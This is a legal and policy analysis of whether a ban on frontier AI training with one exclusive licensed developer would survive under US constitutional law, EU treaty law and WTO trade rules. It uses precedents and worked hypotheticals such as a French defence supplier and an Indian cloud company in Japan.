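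Courts are especially reluctant to award compensation when a law stops a dangerous or harmful use of property. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer got nothing after Kansas banned alcohol and made his brewery nearly worthless. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered owners to cut down cedar trees that spread disease to apple orchards, and it did not have to pay them for the value of the trees. By analogy, the government could probably order a firm to delete an illegal model without paying for it.

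The monopoly complicates this argument. Kansas did not close the brewery and then give its business to a state-approved competitor. An AI company could say that the government had merely moved a dangerous activity to a laboratory it preferred. The government could reply that the danger depends on who does the training and how well they guard the results, as it does with plutonium. This is reasonable, but the old cases do not quite cover it.

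The government would, however, have to pay for the 4,000 H100s if it seized them and gave them to the exclusive developer. At an assumed $15,000 each, they would cost $60 million. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it required them to hand over part of their crop. Taking a company's weights or secret training methods for the developer to use would probably also require payment, since the Court has treated trade secrets as property.

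An order to move the chips to a monitored data centre falls between a closure and a seizure. A court would probably treat the order as regulation if the owner could still use and sell the chips, but it would look more like a seizure if officials controlled access. At two dollars per chip-hour, three weeks offline during the move would cost about $4 million in lost rent. To reduce opposition from the companies, Congress might choose to pay such costs anyway, as it did for the nuclear material it took over in 1946.

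A claim for compensation normally leads to a payment, so the ban would stay in force while the owners sued.

### State AI laws

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, so Texas could not authorise a training run that Congress had banned. The President could not override state law alone. In Medellín's case, a president tried and failed to do so on the basis of a treaty that Congress had not implemented.

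States could still regulate much of the developer's activity unless Congress stopped them. The federal government has controlled nuclear safety since the 1940s, but in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste, because it accepted that the state's reason was economic. A state could similarly refuse to allow the exclusive developer's data centre because of the water or electricity it would use. If Congress wanted the developer to build in the United States, the statute would have to override such refusals explicitly. It should also specify whether a state may set a lower computing limit than the federal one.

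Congress cannot make state officials enforce the ban. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local police check the backgrounds of gun buyers. A federal ban can be hard to enforce without state help. Many states have legalised marijuana, for example, and the federal government has too few agents to enforce its own ban against every shop and grower. Large AI clusters are far fewer than marijuana shops and growers and much harder to hide, so federal inspectors would depend less on local help.

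### Which challenges are most likely to succeed

The table ranks the challenges from most to least likely to succeed. It leaves out free-speech challenges, which mainly affect bans on publishing research and weights. The order is a judgement based on rulings on other subjects, and the middle rows are the least certain.

| Challenge | Chance of success | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A company objects to a ban that the President imposed without a new Act of Congress | Very high | No ban until Congress passes one |
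| A state refuses an order to enforce the ban | Very high | Federal officials must do the work |
| An owner demands payment for chips or weights that the government took for its own use or the developer's | High | The government pays, and the ban stays |
| A defendant objects to a limit that a foreign body changed with direct effect in American law | About even | An American agency or Congress must adopt each change |
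| A company demands payment for the closure of its training business | Low | The ban stays but could cost billions |
| A hobbyist or university argues that non-commercial training is outside Congress's power | Low | Some non-commercial runs escape the ban |
| A rival argues that favouring one developer is unequal treatment | Very low | Congress must ban everyone or license others |
| A company argues that Congress has no power to ban commercial frontier training | Very low | The whole ban fails |

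## The division of powers in the European Union

France could not join the monopoly as simply as the United States could, because it has transferred part of its lawmaking power to the European Union. The 27 EU countries gave the Union its powers in two treaties, the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Under the principle of conferral, the countries keep every power that the treaties do not give to the Union. A frontier AI treaty would cover some subjects that fall under the Union's powers and others that fall under the countries' powers, so the Union and its countries would probably both have to sign it and share enforcement.

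### Article 114 and a ban on training

The most likely legal basis for an EU-wide ban is Article 114 TFEU, which lets the Union harmonise national laws so that its single market works better. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopt it. In the Council, the law needs the votes of 55 per cent of the countries, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, so no single government can block it. The AI Act of 2024 rests mainly on this article, and so do the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

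The AI Act mostly regulates products. The European Commission says the Act does not cover research and development before a model's release. In July 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, but the preamble to the ban lets companies develop the technical ability to make such images. The ban applies only when someone sells, supplies or uses the system. A ban on training would apply earlier, including to models that their developers might never sell or use.

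The Court of Justice has accepted some fairly drastic bans under Article 114. In 2019 it upheld a directive that stopped most civilians from owning certain semi-automatic guns. The directive was partly a response to terrorism, but common rules also make it easier to trade legal guns across borders. In 2000, however, the Court annulled a ban on nearly all tobacco advertising, because forbidding advertisements on café ashtrays and parasols did nothing to help trade between countries.

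Supporters of a training ban could argue that different national rules would distort the market. If Germany banned frontier training and Poland did not, developers would rent chips in Poland. Opponents could answer that the ban's real aim is safety, and cite a 2006 judgment about an agreement to send airline passengers' data to the United States. The Court held that the predecessor of Article 114 could not support an agreement about public security. Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis is not justified* reports that when the Council's lawyers examined the draft AI Act in 2022, they noted that none of its stated aims concerned public security. The aims of a training ban clearly would.

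A ban on commercial training would probably survive a legal challenge, since the gun case shows that a law can pursue safety as long as it also removes real differences between national markets. The argument is weaker for a university that trains a model and never releases it. The Council could fill that gap with Article 352 TFEU, which applies when the treaties set a goal but give no specific power to reach it. Every government would have to agree.

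An EU country that legislates early, as *A Narrow Path* recommends, may find that the AI Act overrides its law. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially a product-safety law that bars national restrictions on AI unless it authorises them. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* argues that displacing national rules is probably the Act's main effect. A developer in Dublin could therefore ask a court to set aside an Irish training ban. Ireland would reply that the Act cannot displace national rules on research that falls outside its scope. Ireland's argument seems stronger, but it could lose because the Act's preamble mentions restrictions on development as well as on marketing and use.

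### Who may sign the treaty

The ERTA case of 1971 concerned an agreement that European governments were negotiating on the working hours of lorry crews. The European Community, the Union's predecessor, already had rules on the subject. The Court of Justice held that once the Community has common rules, its member countries may no longer take on international obligations that affect them. Article 3(2) TFEU now states this principle, providing that only the Union may conclude an agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope.

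The Union recently applied this to AI. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 members, adopted a convention on AI and human rights in May 2024. According to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the convention overlaps so much with the AI Act and related EU laws that only the Union should join. No national parliament had to ratify it, so none could refuse. Even so, the Council gave its final approval only in April 2026, almost two years after the convention was adopted. According to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

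Governments had argued over the decision to sign in August 2024, when 24 voted in favour and three abstained. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) includes their objections. Portugal maintained that member countries shared the power to conclude the convention with the Union, particularly on matters that the AI Act excludes. France was more concerned that, if only the Union joined, it might have one vote in the convention's governing conference, where its countries could have had 27. The governments agreed that the Union would ask for 27 votes and that, if it failed to get them, the Commission should propose letting the countries join too.

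The convention avoided the most difficult subject by excluding activities that protect national security. A frontier monopoly could not exclude these activities without leaving a large gap. The Council also stated that it would reassess the division of powers for each future AI agreement, so the convention is a weak precedent for a treaty on training.

A monopoly treaty would probably be a mixed agreement, which both the Union and its member states must join. The table shows how they would likely divide the treaty's main duties.

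| Treaty duty | Who could agree to it | Who would mainly enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chip exports | The Union alone, under its trade powers | National export offices and customs |
| Ban commercial frontier training | The Union, probably alone if it already has such a ban | The European Commission or national authorities |
| Help to run and fund the exclusive developer | The Union and its countries, each for itself | The treaty's governing body |
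| Imprison offenders | Mainly the countries | National prosecutors and courts |
| Restrict training by armed forces | The countries | National governments |

The Union could enlarge its share of the treaty-making power by legislating first. The AI Act contains few rules on training as such, so a treaty limiting training might not affect existing EU rules very much. If the Union adopted its own limit of 10^24 FLOP before negotiating the treaty, the two would clearly overlap. The Union's role in research is different, because Article 4(3) TFEU lets member states keep their own programmes whatever the Union does. Member states could also sign the treaty without the Union, as all 27 did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they would then risk breaching the ERTA rule where the treaty covers exports and commercial training.

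### What happens if one parliament refuses

The Union normally waits for all its countries to ratify a mixed agreement, and they have no deadline. In October 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia, with about 3.6 million people, held up the Union's trade agreement with Canada by refusing to let Belgium sign. After Wallonia gave way, the Union applied most of the agreement provisionally from September 2017. Cyprus's parliament voted against the agreement in 2020, but provisional application continued because the Cypriot government did not formally notify the Union that ratification had failed.

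The Union could apply its part of an AI treaty in the same way. Export controls and the ban on commercial training would take effect while national parliaments debated the military and criminal clauses. That would stop the imagined firm from training its model, but a national army could still train one.

The other governments can also try to overcome a refusal by offering concessions. After Dutch voters rejected an EU agreement with Ukraine in an advisory referendum in 2016, EU leaders adopted a decision clarifying, among other things, that the agreement did not promise Ukraine membership. The Netherlands ratified the agreement the next year. A parliament that objected to an AI monopoly might want a larger concession, such as a seat on the developer's board or part of its data centre.

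If a country still refuses to ratify a treaty, the Union can join without it. In 2023 the Union joined the Istanbul Convention on violence against women although Hungary, Bulgaria and several other members had not ratified it. The Court of Justice had advised two years earlier that the Council may wait for every country to agree but does not have to. If the Union joined an AI treaty without Hungary, Hungarian companies would still be subject to the Union's training ban, because EU regulations apply throughout the Union. Hungary itself would have no obligations to other treaty members regarding prison terms or its own military laboratories.

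### Lowering the limit from abroad

EU law also limits how much power the Union can give the treaty's officials. In the 1958 *Meroni* case, which concerned bodies in Brussels that ran a levy on scrap metal, the Court held that a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not broad discretion over policy. The Court relaxed this a little in 2014, when it let an EU agency ban short selling (betting that a share will fall) in an emergency because the law set out precise conditions for such a ban.

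Opinion 1/76 applied similar reasoning to an international body. Several European countries, including Switzerland, wanted a fund that would pay owners of surplus Rhine barges to take them out of service. The Court found that the Community could help create such a fund, and that the fund's powers were defined precisely enough to count as purely executive. It still rejected the draft agreement, partly because the agreement gave a few national governments most of the control and the Community's own institutions little.

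MIRI's draft would have trouble under both rulings. Its Director-General could lower the training limit immediately on security grounds that leave plenty of room for judgement, and the Union would at first have no vote on confirming the change. The Council of the EU must also normally agree the Union's position before a treaty body adopts decisions with legal effect. The Council could not do this if the Director-General acted overnight.

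A safer law would let the Commission adopt each new limit, within a range and by criteria that the Parliament and the Council had approved. The Commission can already adjust the AI Act's computing thresholds by a delegated act, a legally binding change that the Parliament or the Council can block. Such acts may change only "non-essential" parts of a law. A company would probably argue that the figure separating lawful training from a crime is essential, so the range should be narrow.

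### National security

Article 4(2) TEU makes national security "the sole responsibility" of each EU country. Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves that power intact, and the Act does not apply to AI systems sold, supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private company does the work, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* sets out.

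In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking security. The case concerned French and Belgian rules that made telecoms companies keep data on their customers' calls and internet use. The Court allowed a country facing a serious and genuine threat to order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body. It also distinguished duties imposed on private companies from work that the state does itself, which helps a government that trains models in its own laboratory more than one that hires a contractor.

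Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the AI Act's exclusion conflicts with this case law, and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Parliament and the Council can limit the scope of their own statute but can't exempt a contractor from the EU treaties, the Charter of Fundamental Rights or other EU laws.

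Later cases mostly concern what a government must prove. In 2018 the Court ruled that Austria, which had given its state printing office the contract to print passports without inviting other bids, had not shown why a confidential tender would not have been enough. In March 2026 an Advocate General, whose opinions advise the judges but do not bind them, considered Estonia's power to keep Huawei equipment out of 5G networks. Jones Day's *EU Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures* (2026) reports that such a rule remains subject to strict proportionality review. In September another Advocate General took a similar view of Lithuania's exclusion of two companies from public contracts. The authorities must assess each company individually, give reasons and let it challenge the decision in court, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Communiqué de presse n° 122/26*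 (2026).

Secret evidence makes this harder. In *ZZ* (2013), the Court held that a person excluded from a country on security grounds must at least learn the essence of the reasons. *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes a Hungarian system in which immigration officials had to follow a security agency's opinion without knowing the reasons for it. If a national authority relied on an intelligence service's opinion to refuse someone permission to train a model, a court would probably want more than the service's conclusion.

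Article 346 TFEU is a more specific exception. It allows a country to withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and to protect its production of and trade in arms. The protection for arms must not distort competition in civilian goods, and it covers products on a list the Council drew up in 1958. The list includes military electronics but not general-purpose AI models. In 2012 the Court considered a turntable that the Finnish army had bought for testing electronic warfare equipment. It held that an item with largely similar civilian uses qualifies only if its own design is specifically military. A model trained on general text and later adapted for an army would probably fail that test, because almost all the computing would have gone into its general, civilian training.

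### Prison terms

The Union cannot send anyone to prison. Article 83 TFEU lets it set minimum rules on crimes and penalties through directives, which each country then writes into its own law. The article's first paragraph lists serious cross-border crimes such as terrorism, arms trafficking and computer crime. Training an AI model is not on the list, and "computer crime" here generally means offences such as hacking. The Council can add to the list only by unanimous vote, as it did in 2022 for breaches of EU sanctions.

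The second paragraph is more promising because it lets the Union require criminal penalties when they are essential for enforcing rules it has already harmonised. The Union used it in 2014 to make countries set maximum sentences of at least four years for serious insider dealing. A directive on training could set a similar minimum, which would still let France choose a maximum of twenty years and Sweden one of four. Any government that thought the draft threatened fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system could suspend the talks and send the matter to national leaders. Denmark takes no part in these directives. Ireland, which hosts many of Europe's data centres, may choose whether to join each one.

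Member states can also add criminal penalties on their own, provided they do not punish the same conduct twice. The European Parliament and Council of the EU expressly allow this in their July 2026 bans on certain AI systems. But even with a directive, if a monopoly treaty required ten years in prison for illegal training, each of the 27 member states would need its own law to impose that sentence.

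### The freedom to conduct a business

A developer that lost its training business could rely on Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business. A law may limit this freedom for a legitimate purpose if the limit is proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. The EU defended its July 2026 bans on these grounds, stressing that they were narrow. A ban on all frontier training would be much broader, but the developer could still build products on smaller models, and a court would probably give lawmakers considerable discretion if the danger were catastrophic.

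Giving one developer exclusive rights needs a separate justification, and the best precedents are about gambling. The Court has let governments give one operator the sole right to offer certain games to limit addiction and fraud, provided they pursue that aim consistently. In 2010 the Court gave German courts grounds to reject state betting monopolies, because the authorities were advertising lotteries heavily and letting commercial slot machines spread. A competitor could make the same complaint if the exclusive developer neglected security to sell more products. Selling products would not in itself be inconsistent, since the ban is meant to prevent dangerous training, not the use of AI.

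It is less clear who would pay for useless equipment. In the Estonian case, the Advocate General treated the removal of Huawei equipment as a limit on the use of property. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, a company would then get compensation only if its burden were disproportionately heavy. Yet in June 2026 a Danish court ordered the state to pay the telecoms company TDC NET about $12 million for having to remove Huawei equipment (Xu 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*). National law can thus be more generous than the EU minimum, so an owner of idle AI chips might be compensated in Denmark but not in Estonia.

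### A French defence supplier above the limit

Suppose an EU law bans private training above 10^24 FLOP but exempts exclusively military work, as the AI Act does. The law also gives the Commission's AI Office the same inspection powers it received over certain AI systems in July 2026. A French defence supplier uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that analyses satellite images. The supplier claims the work is for national security, and the French defence ministry agrees.

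The AI Office would first have to find out whether the work is exclusively military, and could demand contracts and sales plans to do so. If the supplier has offered a version to insurance companies, the exclusion does not apply to that version. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* explains that a military system that someone later uses for civilian purposes comes within the AI Act. If every customer is an army, the AI Office has to stop, and only the French authorities may investigate. France could still be in breach of the international treaty, which might have no military exception.

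The AI Office could inspect the supplier's premises in France, copy its records and call on the French police if the company resisted. Where French law requires a warrant, a French judge would check that the inspection was neither arbitrary nor excessive, but could not decide whether it was necessary. The main obstacle would be defence secrets, which France could invoke Article 346 to withhold. Inspectors might then be able to see electricity bills but not training logs.

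The competent court would depend on who sued whom:

- The supplier would challenge the AI Office's decisions in the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, with an appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice.
- The Commission would sue France in the Court of Justice. If it accused France of misusing Article 346, it could skip the usual preliminary steps under Article 348, and the judges would hear the case in private.
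- A French prosecutor would take the supplier to a French criminal court, which could ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the EU ban.
- The supplier would challenge an order from a French ministry or regulator in the French administrative courts, up to the Conseil d'État.

A French court might accept a security claim that the Court of Justice would reject. After *La Quadrature du Net*, the French government asked the Conseil d'État to declare that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The Conseil refused in April 2021, but reserved the right to set aside EU law that left France's constitutional interests, including national security, without effective protection. It also let France keep most of its data retention for the time being, because the terrorist threat was serious enough.

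The AI Office's daily penalties might not stop the supplier either. The wording of the cap is unclear, but if it means 5 per cent of average daily turnover, a company with €2 billion in annual turnover would pay at most about €274,000 a day, or just under €10 million for a 36-day run.

The Commission's quickest remedy would be an emergency order from the Court of Justice. In July 2017 it asked the Court to stop Poland from logging in the Białowieża Forest, and the Court issued a provisional order within a week. At that speed, if the Commission applied on day eight, when the supplier crossed the limit, it would have an order on day fifteen. The order would bind France, which would then have to stop its own supplier. But Poland kept logging, citing public safety, until the Court threatened it in November with a penalty of at least €100,000 a day. A similar delay by France would give the supplier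 more than the three further weeks it would need.

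## World Trade Organization rules on a national AI monopoly

A ban that a country's own courts uphold can still break its trade commitments to other countries. More than 160 governments belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A member state that closed its market to foreign developers, cloud providers and chip buyers could expect complaints from WTO members outside the AI treaty. Only governments can bring them. A panel, usually of three trade specialists, hears the case and can recommend that the country change its law, but cannot annul it.

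The two most relevant agreements are the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). GATT covers goods, including chips. GATS covers services, such as renting out computers in a data centre or selling access to a model. Governments have never settled which agreement applies to downloaded files, so model weights sold as downloads could fall under either.

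### Chips

Under Article XI of the GATT, a government may tax imports and exports but generally may not ban them, set quotas or demand discretionary licences. A training ban does none of these things if it regulates what people do with chips inside the country and treats foreign and domestic chips alike. Requiring every owner of a hundred H100s to register them would probably comply, but a rule that only the exclusive developer may import H100s would clearly breach Article XI.

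Export restrictions are harder to reconcile with the GATT. MAGIC would have its members restrict chip sales to countries that stay outside, which breaks Article XI. Letting treaty partners buy freely would also breach Article I, because an advantage for one country's trade must go to every WTO member. A WTO panel ruling on China's complaint (2022) found that the United States broke Article I when it exempted Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea from extra duties on steel and aluminium. *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022) reports that three parallel rulings also found that American import quotas broke Article XI.

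Article XVII of the GATT covers companies with exclusive privileges from a government. When they trade abroad, they must base their purchases and sales on commercial grounds, such as price and quality, and not favour one country's firms. If the exclusive developer bought chips only from companies in treaty countries, a chipmaking country outside the treaty could object. The article largely exempts purchases for government use, which might protect a pure research laboratory. A developer that sold its models to the public would find the exemption harder to claim.

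### Cloud computing and model access

A country's duties under the GATS depend largely on its schedule, which lists the services it has opened to foreigners and the conditions it attached. For a listed service, Article XVI prohibits limits on the number of suppliers, expressly including monopolies, unless the schedule reserves them. Article XVII prohibits treating foreign suppliers worse than domestic ones. If a country never listed a service, it can grant a monopoly over it without breaking either article.

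In the 1990s, most rich countries listed computer services, including data processing, which is probably the old category closest to renting out chips. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, read a Chinese promise about distributing sound recordings as covering distribution over the internet, so arguing that nobody in the 1990s had frontier AI in mind would not help much.

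The most useful precedent is a case Antigua and Barbuda brought in 2003, complaining that American laws stopped its companies from taking bets over the internet. The United States replied that it had never meant to open gambling to foreigners. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that the American schedule of commitments covered gambling anyway, and that a complete ban on a listed service amounts to a quota of zero.

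A ban on renting out chips for training runs above 10^24 FLOP also looks like a quota of zero. The government could answer that the ban is a technical standard, since companies may still host any number of smaller runs. That argument is reasonable if the ban applies to every supplier, but much weaker under a monopoly, which exempts one supplier.

The developer's location could also cause a problem, because Article II of the GATS forbids a country from favouring one foreign country's services over another's, even in sectors it has not listed. If the developer sold access to its models from Singapore, a possible site for MAGIC, a member state that blocked similar Indian models would be admitting a Singaporean service while refusing an Indian one.

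Article VIII allows a government to create a new monopoly in a service it has already listed, but the government must notify the WTO at least three months ahead and negotiate compensation with the countries that lose business, as it would under Article XXI if it withdrew the promise altogether. Compensation normally means opening some other service market. If the talks fail, an affected country can ask arbitrators to set the terms, and it may withdraw equivalent benefits if the government ignores those terms. The monopolist must also not abuse its position in neighbouring markets that the country has opened. For example, an exclusive developer that sold a medical chatbot could not overcharge rival chatbot makers for access to the underlying model.

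The United States tried this route after losing to Antigua. By the end of 2007 it had reached deals with the European Union, Canada and Japan, offering access to markets such as warehousing and technical testing. Antigua refused to settle and asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, but arbitrators allowed only $21 million. Compensation for closing the frontier AI market would probably cost far more, since several countries have companies that hope to sell it. But countries inside the treaty could agree not to claim compensation, so only countries outside it would need to be paid.

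### Protecting life and public order

A government can defend a measure that breaks a trade rule under Article XX of the GATT or Article XIV of the GATS, which permit measures necessary to protect human life or health. The GATS also permits measures necessary to maintain public order when there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A treaty meant to prevent human extinction easily fits these aims, so the dispute would be about whether the government's measures were necessary.

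Panels weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. The complaining government can then propose a less restrictive alternative, and the defending government must show that the alternative would protect people less well or is not realistically available. When France banned asbestos, Canada argued that safety rules for handling it were enough. The Appellate Body disagreed in 2001, because France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease and such rules could not be relied on to do that. It also accepted that a government may act on a respected minority opinion among scientists. This helps governments defend restrictions on AI, since experts disagree widely about the danger.

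Licensing is the obvious alternative to an AI monopoly, and a non-member could point to ControlAI's own proposal to license training above 10^25 FLOP. The defending government would answer that licensed companies would still race one another, and that weights could leak from each additional laboratory. This answer seems good but incomplete. The complaining state could ask, as a rival firm might in a national court, why its own laboratory would be more dangerous than the exclusive developer's if it had the same guards and inspectors.

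Both articles also open by requiring that a measure not discriminate arbitrarily between countries or disguise protectionism, and otherwise good defences often fail this test. The Appellate Body accepted that the American gambling laws were necessary, but the United States lost because another statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. Brazil justified its ban on importing retreaded tyres, since piles of old tyres breed mosquitoes that spread disease, but lost in 2007 partly because it let in tyres from its neighbours. Rangel's *WTO General Exceptions* counts two successes in 48 attempts to use these exceptions. The count comes from Public Citizen, a campaign group critical of trade law. A ban that did not favour local firms would probably have better odds. An AI treaty would best help its members meet the condition by admitting any country on the same terms.

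### Security and the meaning of an emergency

Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in three situations. The action must relate to fissionable materials, to trade in arms or military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The GATS has a similar clause in Article XIV bis. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, note that every WTO dispute on the GATT clause has concerned the last situation.

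The clause on fissionable materials covers only those materials and the materials from which they are made, so advocates who compare AI to nuclear weapons could not use it to restrict trade in chips or model weights. A model that could help design a bomb is connected to uranium only in the loose sense that a physics textbook is. Governments could amend the article to mention AI, but an amendment would need acceptance by two-thirds of WTO members and would bind only those that accepted it. The clause on military supplies might justify refusing chips to a foreign army, but it would not cover refusing them to an ordinary cloud company.

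That leaves the emergency clause, which a WTO panel first interpreted in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had made lorries and trains travelling from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan go through Belarus instead of crossing the Russia-Ukraine border, and had banned some goods from passing at all. Russia argued that no panel could review a government's security decisions, and the United States agreed.

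The panel held that whether an emergency exists is an objective fact that a panel can check. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not count. Once there is an emergency, the government decides for itself what is necessary, provided that it names its security interests in good faith and the measure could plausibly serve them. Russia won despite explaining very little, because the UN General Assembly had already recognised the situation as an armed conflict.

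Under WTO rules, an emergency can fall short of war. Teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) include a 2020 ruling in which a WTO panel found that an emergency existed after Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar. The panel let Saudi Arabia keep a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but it found no plausible link between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel.

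The American defences in the 2022 steel cases failed at the first step, because the United States mainly cited global excess steel capacity and the panels did not accept this as an emergency. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022) suggests that citing the war in Ukraine instead would probably not have changed the result.

In the other case, the United States required goods made in Hong Kong to be labelled "China" after Beijing passed a national security law for the territory. The WTO panel held that an emergency must be "of the utmost gravity", meaning a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between countries. The United States and Hong Kong still traded much as before and kept their agreements on tax and air services, so the panel found no emergency. It added that an emergency depends on how badly relations have suffered, whatever the cause.

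This reasoning is a problem for an AI monopoly because a system that might escape human control may not create an emergency in *international relations*, however grave the danger, if governments are getting on well. A member state that traded normally with India in everything except frontier AI would struggle to show that their relations had nearly broken down. It would have a stronger case against a country that was racing to build superintelligence while others threatened to sabotage its project, as the MIRI draft would allow. The Hong Kong panel also accepted that the emergency may lie in relations among other countries, so a small state might rely on a crisis between the United States and China. Even then, a permanent monopoly could be hard to defend once the crisis had passed.

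### A Security Council mandate

A separate clause, Article XXI(c), protects action that a country takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security, and the government would not have to prove an emergency. A binding Security Council resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 would create such an obligation, but joining the AI treaty alone would not.

The protection would cover only what the resolution's wording requires. If the Council required states to prevent private frontier training, they could refuse foreign companies permission to train. They would find it harder to defend a rule that the exclusive developer must buy its chips from treaty members, or that nobody else may sell a finished model. To protect the monopoly as well as the ban, the Council would have to name the developer and *decide* that states must exempt it, since merely calling on them to do so would probably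 create no obligation.

### Appeals that nobody hears

All seven seats on the WTO's Appellate Body are vacant. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, arguing that the judges invented rules that governments had never agreed to. The European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) dates the end of guaranteed binding rulings to 11 December 2019. On 24 November 2026, a proposal from 132 members to start filling the seats failed for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

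A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a body with no judges, and the ruling never takes effect. The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023 (Larson, *US appeals WTO verdicts on steel tariffs*, 2023). It had already announced that it would keep the Hong Kong labelling rule (Fortune, *WTO tells US goods from Hong Kong are not made in China*, 2022). In February 2026 it did the same with a ruling on tax credits, at a meeting where it also blocked appointments (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

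Some WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan and Brazil, have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. In disputes outside that agreement, a country in the AI monopoly could lose a case, block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, and keep its policy. But it would have no reliable protection either, because a country outside the monopoly could use the same tactic to keep retaliatory tariffs on its cars.

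### Diamonds and refrigerants

The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, is meant to stop rebel armies from funding wars with rough diamonds. Participants certify their diamonds and trade them only with one another, which appears to break Articles I and XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). WTO members granted a waiver that year and later renewed it, without deciding whether the scheme needed one. A waiver formally requires the approval of three-quarters of WTO members, but they normally act by consensus, so a single member outside an AI agreement could hold up a waiver for it. An AI waiver would also have to cover services, which the diamond waiver did not.

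The Montreal Protocol banned imports of ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and later exports to them, without a waiver. During the negotiations, a GATT legal expert advised that the existing exceptions would probably cover these bans. No government has ever challenged them at the WTO, and every UN member eventually joined the protocol, so no panel has tested the advice. The protocol also let a non-member trade like a member if it showed that it obeyed the same limits. An AI treaty should copy this clause. A country that banned frontier training but distrusted the exclusive developer could then keep buying chips, and the restrictions would be harder to call arbitrary.

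### An Indian cloud company in Japan

Suppose Japan has joined the AI treaty and India has not. An Indian cloud company with a data centre in Osaka asks to host a customer's training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP on 4,000 H100s. Japan refuses, because only the exclusive developer may train above 10^24 FLOP, and India complains to the WTO.

India's best claim is under Article XVI of the GATS. Japan opened computer services to foreign companies in the 1990s but has now reserved part of them for one supplier. A claim that Japan favours its own companies would probably fail, since a Japanese cloud provider would also be refused. That would change if the developer rented extra computers only from Japanese providers.

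Japan would first argue that its ban protects life, and India would propose a licence with on-site international inspectors instead. Japan has perhaps a better than even chance of showing that the ban is necessary, if it can produce serious scientists who think that several frontier laboratories are much more dangerous than one. Its chance of passing the test for arbitrary discrimination depends more on the treaty. The ban looks like a safety rule if India could join tomorrow on the same terms as Japan, but more like a cartel if the founders had kept India out or offered it a smaller share of the benefits. The security exception would be a poor fallback while the two countries remain on good terms.

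A WTO complaint by India would not save the contract. The two governments must first hold talks for up to 60 days, and Japan could then block India's first request for a panel, though not the second. Ukraine waited two and a half years from its complaint to the published ruling, whereas the training run would take only 36 days. If India won, Japan would have to change its law from then on but would owe the company nothing.

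Japan could also block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, because India has not joined the arbitration arrangement. If the company were Brazilian, arbitrators could hear the appeal, and Brazil might eventually win the right to retaliate up to the value of the lost trade. For this one contract, that value would be less than the $6.9 million in rent, since the company could rent out the same chips for other work. Brazil would do better to base its claim on all the large training runs that its companies could have hosted in Japan.

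## Licensing of frontier AI under current law

None of the main AI laws in force requires permission for large training runs, so Japan, for example, could not refuse an Indian company permission for one. Governments have come closer to licensing finished models. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to one company's newest models and asked another company to hold back a release. China reviews chatbots before the public can use them.

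### American federal action in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company at first shared it only with the US government and a few dozen vetted organisations. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack computers. The Director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

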